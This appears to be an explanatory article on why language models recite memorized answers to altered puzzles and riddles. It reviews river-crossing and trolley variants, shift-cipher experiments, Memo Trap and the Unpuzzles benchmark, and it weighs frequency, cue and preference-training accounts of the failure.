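# Why language models recite memorized answers to altered problems

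## What an altered problem is, and three explanations for reciting the old answer

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it. Most of them answer famous puzzles, riddles and moral dilemmas well, since these appear online with their answers. But if someone changes a detail so that the usual answer no longer fits, a model often still gives that answer. Psychologists and computer scientists have built tests around this failure because it is evidence about whether a model works out an answer from the question or retrieves it from its training.

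An altered problem is a well-known problem, called the original problem, with a detail changed and most of the wording kept. A recited answer is the original problem's answer, or its method of solution, given to the altered problem.

One much-shared example is the river-crossing puzzle. A farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only him and one of them. If he leaves them alone together, the wolf will eat the goat or the goat will eat the cabbage. The shortest solution takes seven crossings, including one to bring the goat back. On 22 June 2024 the mathematician Timothy Gowers posted an altered version on X, in which the farmer has two chickens and the boat has room for one person and two animals, so one crossing is enough. According to his post, which the website FavTutor reproduces, ChatGPT's answer was five times the correct number. Another user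 reported the same day that Claude 3.5's answer was three times the correct number. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes a variant in which the farmer didn't need to cross the river, but GPT-4o proposed nine crossings.

The answers of five and three both differ from the original puzzle's seven. A farmer ferrying two animals one at a time would need three crossings, and a farmer with three loads would need five. The models seem to have reused the original's back-and-forth method but not its number, so the definition of a recited answer has to include a recited method.

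The second case is a moral one, the trolley problem. In the original, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. The usual answer is to pull the lever. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), an online collection of trick prompts, changed the five people into five dead people and left one living person on the side track. The right answer is now to leave the lever alone. Someone who counts lives and someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person for the sake of others will agree on this, so the change removes the dilemma. As of November 2024, only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were listed in the note under the prompt as having solved it. The collection describes the general failure as a model mistaking the prompt for the unmodified problem and answering that instead. In this case, the old answer would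 kill a living person to save people who are already dead.

These replies are now dated, and cpldcpu already noted in that November version that models had steadily improved, especially since OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning before it replies and can correct early mistakes as it goes. But the failure has not disappeared. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning switched off, and all nine were less accurate on altered riddles than on the originals.

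A wrong answer to an altered problem doesn't prove recitation, since the model may have miscounted. The evidence is stronger when the wrong answer matches the original problem's answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one hiding a car and the other two hiding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat, and the contestant then does better to switch. cpldcpu also lists an inverse version, with cars behind two doors and a donkey behind the third, in which the host reveals a car. The first pick now hides a car two times in three, so the contestant should stay. Most models instead gave a strategy for winning the donkey. Other alterations make the problem unsolvable. For example, nobody can measure four litres with a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug, since they can only measure multiples of six, and at that time no model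 had answered this one correctly.

People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Someone who has practised a routine recognizes a familiar pattern and applies the routine where it does not fit. The comparison, drawn by cpldcpu, describes the behaviour but does not explain it. An explanation for language models has to start from how they compute an answer and how they come to compute it that way.

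### How a model computes an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It takes a prompt, the text a user supplies, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. Because sampling is partly random, the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A screenshot of one reply is therefore weak evidence about a model, and careful experimenters either repeat the question many times or read the probabilities directly.

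A convenient measure for the second method is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the recited answer's probability to the right answer's. If a model gives the recited answer a probability of 0.8 and the right answer 0.2, the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a negative value means the right answer is more likely.

Inside the model, each token has a running list of numbers, a vector, which every layer reads from and adds its result to. This is the residual stream. The layers contain attention heads, components that copy information from chosen earlier tokens to the token in hand. A head gives each available token a score s and turns the scores into weights with the formula

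w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k),

where w_j is the weight of token j and the sum runs over all the tokens that the head can read. The weights add up to one, so whatever one token gains the others lose. A lead of three in the score means about twenty times the weight. A head that puts nearly all its weight on "farmer" and "crossings" passes on almost nothing about the size of the boat, although a different head in the same layer may pick that up. After the last layer the model converts the residual stream at the final token into the probabilities for the next one. Since that stream is a sum of contributions, some parts of the model can push towards the recited answer while others push towards the right one.

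Attention heads can use only the current token and earlier ones, so when a model processes the opening words of a puzzle, it has no access to the changed detail two lines later. In June 2024, one user pasted the two-chicken question five times into a single prompt and, in a post that FavTutor quotes, reported the right answer in all 15 attempts. The repetition may have helped because every token in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first, but nobody checked this inside the model.

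### How a model learns

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token in enormous amounts of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually follows, so each time a puzzle appears with the same solution, that solution becomes more probable. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. If it receives a question, it may produce the answer or more questions of the same sort, as in an exam paper.

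All later training is called post-training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests with good replies, and it learns to respond to the user. In preference training, human raters compare replies to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgements and use it to score replies in their place. Reinforcement learning is the general method of raising the probability of replies that receive a reward. Preference training is often a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from a reward model. The reward can also come from an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a piece of code. Developers of reasoning models use these automatic checks to train models to write out long chains of working before the final reply.

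### Three accounts of the recited answer

On the frequency account, a model favours answers and tasks that were common in its training text. cpldcpu blames the failures on the "frequent occurrence" of the unmodified problems in that text. *GIM* (2026), a set of test problems for language models, includes a river crossing with a dove whose lift changes the weight in the boat. Its commentary on that problem ranks the wolf-goat-cabbage puzzle among the reasoning problems most heavily represented in training data. Both claims are plausible, but neither is backed by a count. Frequency can affect how a model handles a kind of task, so that it treats anything resembling a river crossing as the familiar puzzle, or which answer it gives, so that it favours a common number or phrase whatever the question was. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*,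 summarize earlier work by McCoy and colleagues as showing that both kinds of frequency affect accuracy. In the Bayesian form of the account, a common answer has a high prior probability, which the details of the prompt have to overcome.

The cue account holds that the error occurs while the model computes the answer. A familiar or salient phrase outweighs the rest of the prompt, so the changed detail has too little influence on the result. The phrase may be salient because it comes from a famous puzzle, but on this account any wording that strongly suggests one kind of answer could have the same effect, even in a question nobody has asked before.

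On the script account, the model learned during preference training to give a set response to a topic it recognizes. Raters who see many questions about sacrificing one person for others may consistently prefer a certain verdict, or a reply that declines to choose. The model then learns to give that reply whenever the topic comes up, largely regardless of the details of the case. This account is easier to refute than the other two because it is more specific about when the habit arose.

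### What each account predicts

Four tests could in principle tell the explanations apart. An experimenter can (a) reword the altered problem without changing its logic, (b) mask one phrase by hiding it from the model or replacing it with something neutral, (c) compare a base model with its post-trained version, or (d) compare moral problems with logical ones.

| Test | Frequency account | Cue account | Script account |
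|---|---|---|---|
| (a) New wording, same logic | Recitation fades as the text loses its resemblance to the original; a very common answer may keep some pull | Recitation stops if the cue is gone and continues if it remains | Recitation continues as long as the topic is recognizable |
| (b) One phrase masked | Small change, much the same whichever phrase is missing | Large change for one phrase, little for the others | Small change, unless the phrase identifies the topic |
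| (c) Base model against post-trained version | Recitation already in the base model | Recitation already in the base model | Weak or absent in the base model, appearing with preference training |
| (d) Moral against logical problems | No difference between equally well-known problems | No difference between equally strong cues | Mostly in topics on which raters had firm preferences, moral ones above all |

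The main use of rewording a problem is to check whether the model can do the reasoning at all. Malek and colleagues turned a simplified puzzle about chameleons that change colour into one about football fans who change clubs, which takes the same steps to solve. A model that solves the football version but fails the chameleon version has the necessary logic, so something about the familiar version is getting in the way. The test is less useful for identifying what interferes, because a complete retelling removes the resemblance to the training text and any individual cue at the same time.

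Masking is a finer method, and the experiments of June 2024 include some amateur attempts at it. One user, quoted by FavTutor, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the two-chicken problem on the first attempt once "animals" replaced "chickens". Another found that a model got a river crossing right when the prompt asked for the fastest way and left out the word "trips". DailyAI took this as a sign that the word brings back the solutions of many similar problems. But that user had also told the model to reason step by step, and that instruction alone might have been enough. Even if masking "trips" alone produced the right answer, the experimenter would still have to mask other phrases of similar length, one at a time, to find out whether that word matters in particular or whether any damage to the familiar text would have the same effect.

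Comparing a base model with its post-trained version tests the script account most directly, but it doesn't distinguish the frequency account from the cue account. A base model may also not answer the question at all, so a count of right and wrong replies would partly measure how often it answers. Comparing the log-odds of the correct and memorized answers avoids this problem. Post-training also has several stages, so a rise in recitation could come from instruction tuning or from reinforcement learning on mathematics, and only models saved between the stages can show which.

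The contrast between moral and logical problems is the weakest of the four when taken alone. Preference training also shapes how a reply looks, and this affects puzzles. cpldcpu attributes the needlessly complicated replies to a prompt about measuring three litres with a 1-litre and a 2-litre jug to "a need to write itemized lists". If raters have rewarded orderly lists of steps, replies to a one-step puzzle will suffer from a kind of script, though one that concerns form. Models can also get a moral question wrong without any obvious script. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compares two scenarios about a campaign to release prisoners, who were wrongfully convicted in one and rightfully convicted in the other. People judged the second campaign much less moral, while the four models in the study mostly treated the two as equal. This looks more like one word having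 too little influence than like a script, although the models could have learned to approve of prison campaigns in general.

### Why more than one account can be true

The three accounts are compatible because they describe different stages that shape an answer. The frequency account concerns what the model learned in pretraining, the script account concerns what later training added, and the cue account concerns what happens while the model processes the prompt. A phrase such as "wolf, goat and cabbage" can act as a strong cue only because pretraining has tied it to a ferrying routine. The title *Misguided Attention*, which suggests the cue account, is therefore consistent with the text under it, which offers the frequency account.

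Global Nerdy's *Goats, cabbages, and wolves* has a good example of the two together. The blogger told ChatGPT 5 about a picnic by the river with a goat and a cabbage, at which a wolf had just arrived, and asked what to do. The question mentioned no boat or crossing. ChatGPT called it a variation of the classic puzzle, and its answer began with taking the goat across the river. The nouns must have triggered the old answer, since little else of the original was left, but they could not have done so without many copies of the puzzle in the training text. Fascendini and colleagues found that the better models had memorized a riddle, the worse they did on its altered version, and this result can be read in the same two ways.

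Post-training can strengthen or weaken an association of this kind. In a made-up example, a base model given an altered problem has log-odds of 0.5 in favour of the recited answer, and masking one phrase lowers them to −1. After preference training, the log-odds with the phrase unmasked are 2. The phrase contributed 1.5 in the base model and training added another 1.5, so neither the cue nor the script explains the whole result. Masking the phrase in the post-trained model would show how the two are connected. If the log-odds fall back to −1, preference training has made the model more responsive to the cue. If they fall only to 0.5, training has added a preference that does not depend on the phrase, as the script account requires. This experiment needs only a model saved before and after preference training and access to its probabilities. Users of a commercial chatbot normally have neither,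 so the screenshots people posted in 2024 could not have settled the question.

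## Ciphers and well-known quotations: answers pulled towards common text

If language models favour common text, they should do so even in tasks where how common the text is has no bearing on the right answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in a series of experiments in *Embers of Autoregression*, which makes the clearest argument for the frequency account. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it, and the "embers" are the traces this training leaves in a model that people then use for other purposes.

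A language model is a neural network that picks up statistical regularities as it learns to predict the next word in internet text. McCoy and colleagues derive three predictions from this. A model should do better at a task that is common in its training text than at a rare one of equal complexity. It should also do better when the right answer is a likely string of words. A likely prompt should help too, but less often. The likelihood of the answer matters whenever the model is uncertain, whereas a model needs experience of a particular input only for some tasks, such as recalling a person's birthday. These predictions are about relative difficulty and do not imply that any task is impossible.

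### Bayes' rule and the weight of a changed detail

The prediction about likely answers rests on Bayes' rule, which in this setting reads

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer).

The left side is the probability of an answer given the prompt. The prior, P(answer), is the answer's probability before the prompt is taken into account. The likelihood, P(prompt | answer), is the probability of this prompt if that answer were correct. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get actual probabilities, one multiplies the two terms for every candidate answer and divides each product by the sum of the products.

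In a deterministic task, the prior should not affect the answer. An enciphered sentence has only one decoding, so every other sentence has a likelihood of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any prior. But a neural network learns from examples and will rarely learn the likelihood exactly. It gives some wrong answers a small likelihood, and the prior then affects which answer it chooses. McCoy and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that follows Bayes' rule, because the rule describes the problem the model has to solve. They do not claim that the model calculates the prior and the likelihood separately. Only experiments on a model's internal values can show whether it contains anything like a separate prior.

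The same reasoning applies to an altered problem, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose that a model would give the original answer a probability of 0.99 and the new answer 0.01 if it ignored the changed detail. Suppose also that the model treats that detail as 50 times more probable if the new answer is right than if the original is. Multiplying gives 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for the original answer and 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 for the new one. Dividing 0.5 by the sum, 1.49, gives the new answer a probability of about 34%, so the model will usually recite. If the detail is 1,000 times more probable under the new answer, the new answer gets about 91%. The two answers are equally probable when the ratio is 99 to 1.

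In log-odds, the prior favours the recited answer by ln(99), or about 4.6. Evidence of 50 to 1 against that answer subtracts 3.9 and leaves 0.7, while evidence of 1,000 to 1 subtracts 6.9 and leaves −2.3.

For a careful reader, the changed detail rules out the old answer, so the ratio should be infinite. A model with a ratio of 50 uses the detail, but only as weak evidence. This is sometimes reasonable, because people make mistakes when they retell puzzles, and a reader who silently corrects them will usually be right.

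### Decoding ciphers

The main test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People on online forums use this shift, called rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear in explanations of ciphers, the shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it. The other 22 shifts are much rarer in C4, a large collection of web text that McCoy and colleagues used as a stand-in for OpenAI's unpublished training data.

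In one test, the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to decode 100 ordinary sentences from the news site Global Voices, enciphered with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. Each prompt named the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly at a shift of 1 and 76% at a shift of 3, but only 2% at a shift of 2. It decoded about half at a shift of 13 and less than 3% at each of the rare shifts. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% at a shift of 13 and none at any other shift.

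The size of the shift cannot explain this result, since 2 lies between 1 and 3. Frequency does not fully explain it either, because GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mixture of documents than C4 does, but this would be hard to check from outside OpenAI.

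Other pairs of tasks gave the same kind of gap. The accuracies in the table are GPT-4's in 2023.

| Task | Common variant | Accuracy | Rare variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Shift of 13 | 51% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Forming an acronym | From the first letters | 76% | From the second letters | 3% |
| Calculating | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
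| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

Sorting numbers is a partial control for the possibility that the rare variants are simply harder. Ascending and descending order appear about equally often in web text, and GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order is not difficult in itself.

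McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer by keeping the shift at 13 and changing the hidden sentences. The likely sentences were ordinary ones, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the less likely set, a language model replaced some words with improbable ones that fitted the grammar, turning this example into a question about dogs climbing a jungle. The researchers then shuffled the words of these altered sentences to make the least likely set. GPT-4's accuracy was 51% on the likely sentences and 13% on the shuffled ones. When the task was to put the words of a reversed sentence back in order, accuracy fell from 97% to 53%.

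Lower scores show that unlikely answers are harder, and a smaller experiment shows what the models produce instead. Of all the cipher work, it comes closest to an altered problem. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of the ordinary sentences to a similar-looking word that was grammatical but odd, so that "if they don't come" became "if they don't code". They enciphered the results and asked both models to decode them. Both models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the one in the cipher. GPT-4 decoded "of their owl" as "of their own" and "beige responsibility" as "big responsibility". In these cases it decoded nearly everything correctly but gave the familiar wording where the word had been changed.

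GPT-4 could hardly decode text at a shift of 10, and its errors there were different. Some outputs were famous sayings unrelated to the hidden sentence. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor who founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Bayes' rule would lead us to expect this. If a model has learned almost nothing about how the cipher text relates to the plain text, the likelihood is nearly flat, and the answer depends almost entirely on the prior.

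### Models that write out their reasoning

In these 2023 results, the models had to answer immediately. McCoy and colleagues also tested the ciphers with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write intermediate steps before its final answer. This raised decoding accuracy substantially, but accuracy still peaked at shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and was still higher for likely sentences.

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B single seven-letter words in cipher. The words fell into five groups, ranging from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". With a prompt that asked for one letter at a time, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 26% for the least likely words to 70% for the most likely. GPT-4 was almost perfect at the same shifting operation on sequences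 of numbers, so it could do the arithmetic, but something about letters and words got in the way. Malek and colleagues similarly used football fans to show that a model could do the logic of the chameleon puzzle.

Because the model wrote out each letter, Prabhakar and colleagues could see when the final word contradicted the steps. A model might decode S, T, A and Z correctly and then write STAY. At a shift of 4, GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly for 21 of 100 unlikely words, but gave a wrong final answer for 14 of those 21. For likely words, it did so for 7 of 26. The same tendency towards common words also corrected many mistakes. At that shift, GPT-4 got letters wrong but still gave the right final answer for 34 of 100 likely words, compared with one unlikely word.

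This is particularly direct evidence of a pull towards common text, because the model had already written out the correct letters. It also shows that correct steps do not guarantee a correct conclusion, so written reasoning may not prevent recitation.

GPT-4's accuracy also varied in a way that neither memory nor the prior can explain. It fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered as the shift approached 25, because shifting back by 25 places is the same as shifting forward by one. Prabhakar and colleagues interpret this as noisy reasoning, in which the model carries out the operations but may make an error at each one. Accuracy also jumped at 13, which requires the most operations but is the most common cipher, so memory also contributed. Their statistical analysis found separate effects of the answer's probability, the shift's frequency and the number of operations.

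Another of their experiments suggests why writing steps helps. They told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, and its accuracy fell to about the level it had with no steps. The model evidently needed the letters written out. In Bayesian terms, each correct letter the model writes is further evidence for the answer, and enough evidence can outweigh a strong prior.

The first reasoning models did better still, because OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning to use such steps well. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had released that September. The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. GPT-4 had scored 3% at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, while o1-preview scored 99.9%, close to its 100% with first letters.

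Scores this close to 100% can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. In one, every word to be sorted began with the letter i, so the model had to compare later letters too. In the other, the sentences encoded with shifts of 13 and 12 were less likely. On both tasks, o1-preview again did better on the common variant.

On the ciphers, the model decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. This gap of 45 percentage points was larger than GPT-4's gap of 38. The model was much more accurate than GPT-4 on both groups, and did about as well on the least likely sentences as GPT-4 had on the most likely.

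OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users but reported its length in tokens, which gave McCoy and colleagues a second measure of difficulty. In all four tasks they tested for this, the model used more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, even though it got nearly all of both right. For three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks, however, it used almost the same number of tokens on both versions.

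McCoy and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the sensitivity survived. A model that writes its reasoning is still generating likely text, so the bias could enter at each step. It could also enter when the model chooses between lines of reasoning, if it favours the one that leads to a more plausible answer. Two years on, the accuracies of o1-preview are no guide to those of current models, but the finding about measurement still applies. When a model passes a test almost perfectly, its accuracy can no longer show which items are hard for it, though the length of its reasoning still may.

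### Memo Trap: a quotation with a new ending

Memo Trap requires almost none of the work that models had to do in the cipher experiments before they could recite anything. Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu submitted it to a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Of the 99 entries, 11 won prizes.

A typical prompt asks for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and then gives its opening words, "Absence makes the heart grow". The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "heavy" and to "fonder", the ending of the well-known saying. There are 936 such items. Human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every item in the sample they checked. The task requires no arithmetic or logic, and the prompt contains the right answer. A model that chose at random between the two endings would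 be right half the time.

McKenzie and colleagues note that a model might choose "fonder" as the start of a longer ending that reaches "heavy" later. They suggest ruling this out with a full stop after each option, which their printed example already has.

In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as models grew, across a tested range that covered about five orders of magnitude of training compute for all families combined. Two families, Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM, recovered slightly at the largest sizes, but both had started above chance and ended below it. GPT-4 and GPT-4 RLHF, an early version that also had preference training, both scored below chance, and GPT-4 scored below every model in the GPT-3 series. OpenAI supplied these results privately, and McKenzie and colleagues had no further details about either model.

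The comparison bears on the script account because GPT-3, OPT and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla had only been pretrained, so this kind of recitation can occur without preference training. GPT-4 still recited after preference training, but too little is known about the two versions to tell from their scores how much the training changed this.

The effect of later training was clearer in a related task, Resisting Correction, in which a model must repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included. Larger models tended to correct the mistakes. Performance fell more steeply with size in two model families that had been trained on human judgements of their replies, even though developers use such training to make models follow instructions. One explanation is that raters prefer correctly spelled text and so strengthen the habit of correcting it. That would be an effect of preference training but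 not a script, since it applies to any subject.

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline in Memo Trap to a strong prior. A model draws on both its training text and the prompt, and larger models seem to rely more on the training text. Larger models could do worse on the task even if they were better at reading instructions, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without the instruction a small model prefers "fonder" to "heavy" by 9 to 1, and the instruction multiplies the odds of "heavy" by 20. The model then gives "heavy" a probability of 20/29, or about 69%. A large model knows the saying much better and prefers "fonder" by 999 to 1, while the instruction multiplies the odds of "heavy" by 200. It gives "heavy" a probability of only about 17%. The large model does worse because its initial odds in favour of "fonder" are 111 times as high, while the effect of the instruction is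 only ten times as large.

If the prior stops growing while models keep getting better at using instructions, accuracy should eventually recover. Accuracy did recover in Google's PaLM family on several of the contest's other tasks, so the fact that larger models did worse on Memo Trap in 2023 does not imply that the largest models of later years would fail it.

### From unlikely answers to altered puzzles

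The claim that models give the old answer to altered puzzles goes well beyond the claim that they find unlikely answers harder, and some experiments support it better than others. The rare tasks support it least. In one example from McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. It answered 457.6, but the right answer is 490.2, and the familiar temperature conversion would have given 622.4. In another, it had to join the second letters of seven words, which spell PARTIES. It answered PLEEGET, but the more common task of joining the first letters would have given AMPSFMA. In both examples, GPT-4 attempted the rare task and did it badly. A model that recites an old solution instead carries out the common task, perhaps flawlessly, when the user has set a different one. The gap between common and rare tasks therefore shows that practice matters, but it is not evidence that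 models substitute one task for another.

The sentences with one changed word and Memo Trap are better evidence, because their wrong answer is the familiar text itself. They still differ from altered puzzles in an important way. In the cipher experiment the unlikely words were in the answer, whereas in an altered puzzle they are in the prompt and the right answer may be quite ordinary. "One crossing" is hardly stranger than "seven crossings", and in the inverse Monty Hall problem "stay" is no stranger than "switch". If the prior were simply how common an answer is in all text, it would give the old answer little or no advantage.

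The old answer has an advantage only in the company of the old wording. "Seven" becomes overwhelmingly likely once the prompt has mentioned a wolf, a goat, a cabbage and a boat. To cover altered puzzles, Bayes' rule therefore has to take the familiar wording as given:

P(answer | wording, detail) ∝ P(detail | answer, wording) × P(answer | wording).

The prior of 0.99 in the worked example was of this kind. With this change the frequency account can explain recited puzzle answers, but it also becomes similar to the cue account, since in both, familiar wording brings up the old answer. The remaining difference is that in the frequency account the model gives the changed detail considerable weight but a strong prior outweighs it, while in the cue account the detail has little influence to begin with.

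A recited answer alone doesn't reveal whether the model has a strong prior for the old answer or gives too little weight to the altered detail. A prior of 99 to 1 against evidence of 50 to 1 leaves the old answer ahead by about 2 to 1, and so does a prior of 2 to 1 when the model ignores the detail completely. An experimenter would have to measure the prior and the weight of the detail separately, which would be simple for Memo Trap. They could record the log-odds of "fonder" against "heavy" without the instruction about the last word, then again with it. The first figure estimates the prior, and the drop from the first to the second is the weight of the instruction. Repeating both measurements at each model size would also show which of these changes as models grow.

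Some of GPT-4's cipher errors do support the cue account, because a salient phrase influenced answers it should not have affected. When GPT-4 decoded sentences with a shift of 2, words about codes appeared in its answers, although no one would have memorized these sentences. For example, it decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate" as a sentence about a "decryption" and a "programming language". McCoy and colleagues point out that the frequency of answers cannot explain this, because "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". They attribute the errors to the prompt, whose mention of a cipher and decoding made related words more probable in the answer.

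Their temperature experiment is harder to interpret. Both models multiplied by 9/5 and added 32 more accurately when the prompt mentioned a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, although the instruction was otherwise the same. The mention may have cued a general skill or given access to memorized pairs of temperatures. McCoy and colleagues used large, unrounded numbers to make memorized pairs unlikely, but they could not rule them out. A control prompt with an uninformative opening sentence also improved accuracy, and they could not explain why.

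This work barely tests the script account. McCoy and colleagues left instruction tuning out of their analysis, reasoning that pretraining lasts much longer and probably shapes a model more. They tested no base models, and none of their tasks involves a subject on which raters would have had firm moral preferences.

A more general difficulty is that the Bayesian account fits every outcome if nobody measures the prior or the evidence in advance. Under this account, a recited answer means that the prior was stronger, and a correct answer means that the evidence from the altered detail was stronger. Written reasoning can make up some of the difference when that evidence is too weak, and noisy reasoning of the kind that Prabhakar and colleagues describe can arrive at answers that no one has seen before. The account makes a testable prediction only when someone estimates how well a model remembers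 each original problem before testing the altered version, as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles.

Even a good estimate of how well a model remembers the whole puzzle would not explain why small changes in wording affect its answer. Replacing "chickens" with "animals" reportedly let Claude solve the two-chicken crossing, although both versions need the same number of crossings. Some versions of the puzzle have a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain, so "chickens" may have prompted the memorized solution more strongly. Testing this would require measuring how much each word raises the probability of the memorized solution in that sentence, which cannot be worked out from how often the puzzle appears in the training text.

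## Logic puzzles and riddles with the difficulty removed

Malek and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether models that can solve hard puzzles can also solve easier versions of them. They took 97 well-known puzzles and brainteasers from sites such as Wikipedia and Math is Fun and changed each one as little as possible to make the answer obvious. They called the results Unpuzzles. In one of the originals, 100 people walk past a row of 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third goes to every third one and opens it if it is closed or closes it if it is open, and so on. Ten lockers end up open, because only those with square numbers change state an odd number of times. In the altered version only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open. A Gemini model answered ten to both versions.

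### The chameleon puzzle

In another original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour.

Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to become maroon, the numbers of purple and yellow ones must both reach zero, which is possible only if their difference was a multiple of three at the start. The same condition applies to the other pairs if the chameleons are all to become purple or yellow. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can never all be the same colour.

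The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the same as the number of yellow ones. If each purple chameleon meets a yellow one, every chameleon on the island is maroon after 15 meetings. The answer is yes, and a solver needs only to notice that the two numbers are equal.

OpenAI's o1 answered yes, but it used the original puzzle's method. It showed that the number of purple chameleons plus twice the number of yellow ones always leaves the same remainder when divided by three. It then found that maroon was the only final colour that matched the starting remainder, and concluded that all the chameleons could turn maroon. This argument shows only that the remainder doesn't rule maroon out, not that any series of meetings leads there. o1 never mentioned the 15 meetings that would have proved it. Gemini 1.5 Pro also started with remainders and got the answer wrong.

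A test that checks only final answers would count o1's reply as a success. Malek and colleagues therefore measured both whether the final answer was right and whether the reply contained material that belonged to the original puzzle. Four people judged the replies. They counted a solution as copied if it led to a wrong answer and matched the original's solution almost exactly.

| Model | Original puzzles right | Altered puzzles right | Gap in points | Copied solutions, out of 97 |
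|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 36.1 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 34.0 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 | 14 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 | not counted |
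| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 | 22 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 | not counted |

Malek and colleagues write that the gap ranges from 9.1 points for o3 to 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but their tabulated scores give gaps of 13.4 and 61.9 points. They did not count copied solutions for o3 and R1 because these models often gave only a final answer.

The counts make simple carelessness an unlikely explanation for the errors. o1 got 39 of the 97 altered puzzles wrong. It copied the old solution in 22 of those replies, ten more contained something else left over from the original puzzle, and the other seven had no trace of it. GPT-4o solved 19 altered puzzles, but 13 of those solutions also contained an assumption or a step that made sense only in the original.

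One of o1's copied solutions was for the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised. It describes a bright, outspoken woman with a history of political protest and asks which is more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The right answer is the first, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. o1 called this a version of the well-known problem, listed the classic options, explained why the combined option can never be more probable, and chose the bank teller.

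The instructions required the people who altered the puzzles to check that large models still got them wrong, and to try another edit if the models answered correctly. The set therefore contains mostly puzzles that models get wrong, and these scores do not show how often a model would fail on a randomly altered puzzle. The set is also harder on whichever models the writers used for the check. The instructions quote Gemini's reply to the locker puzzle, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's very low score may be partly a result of this selection.

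### The same logic in a new setting

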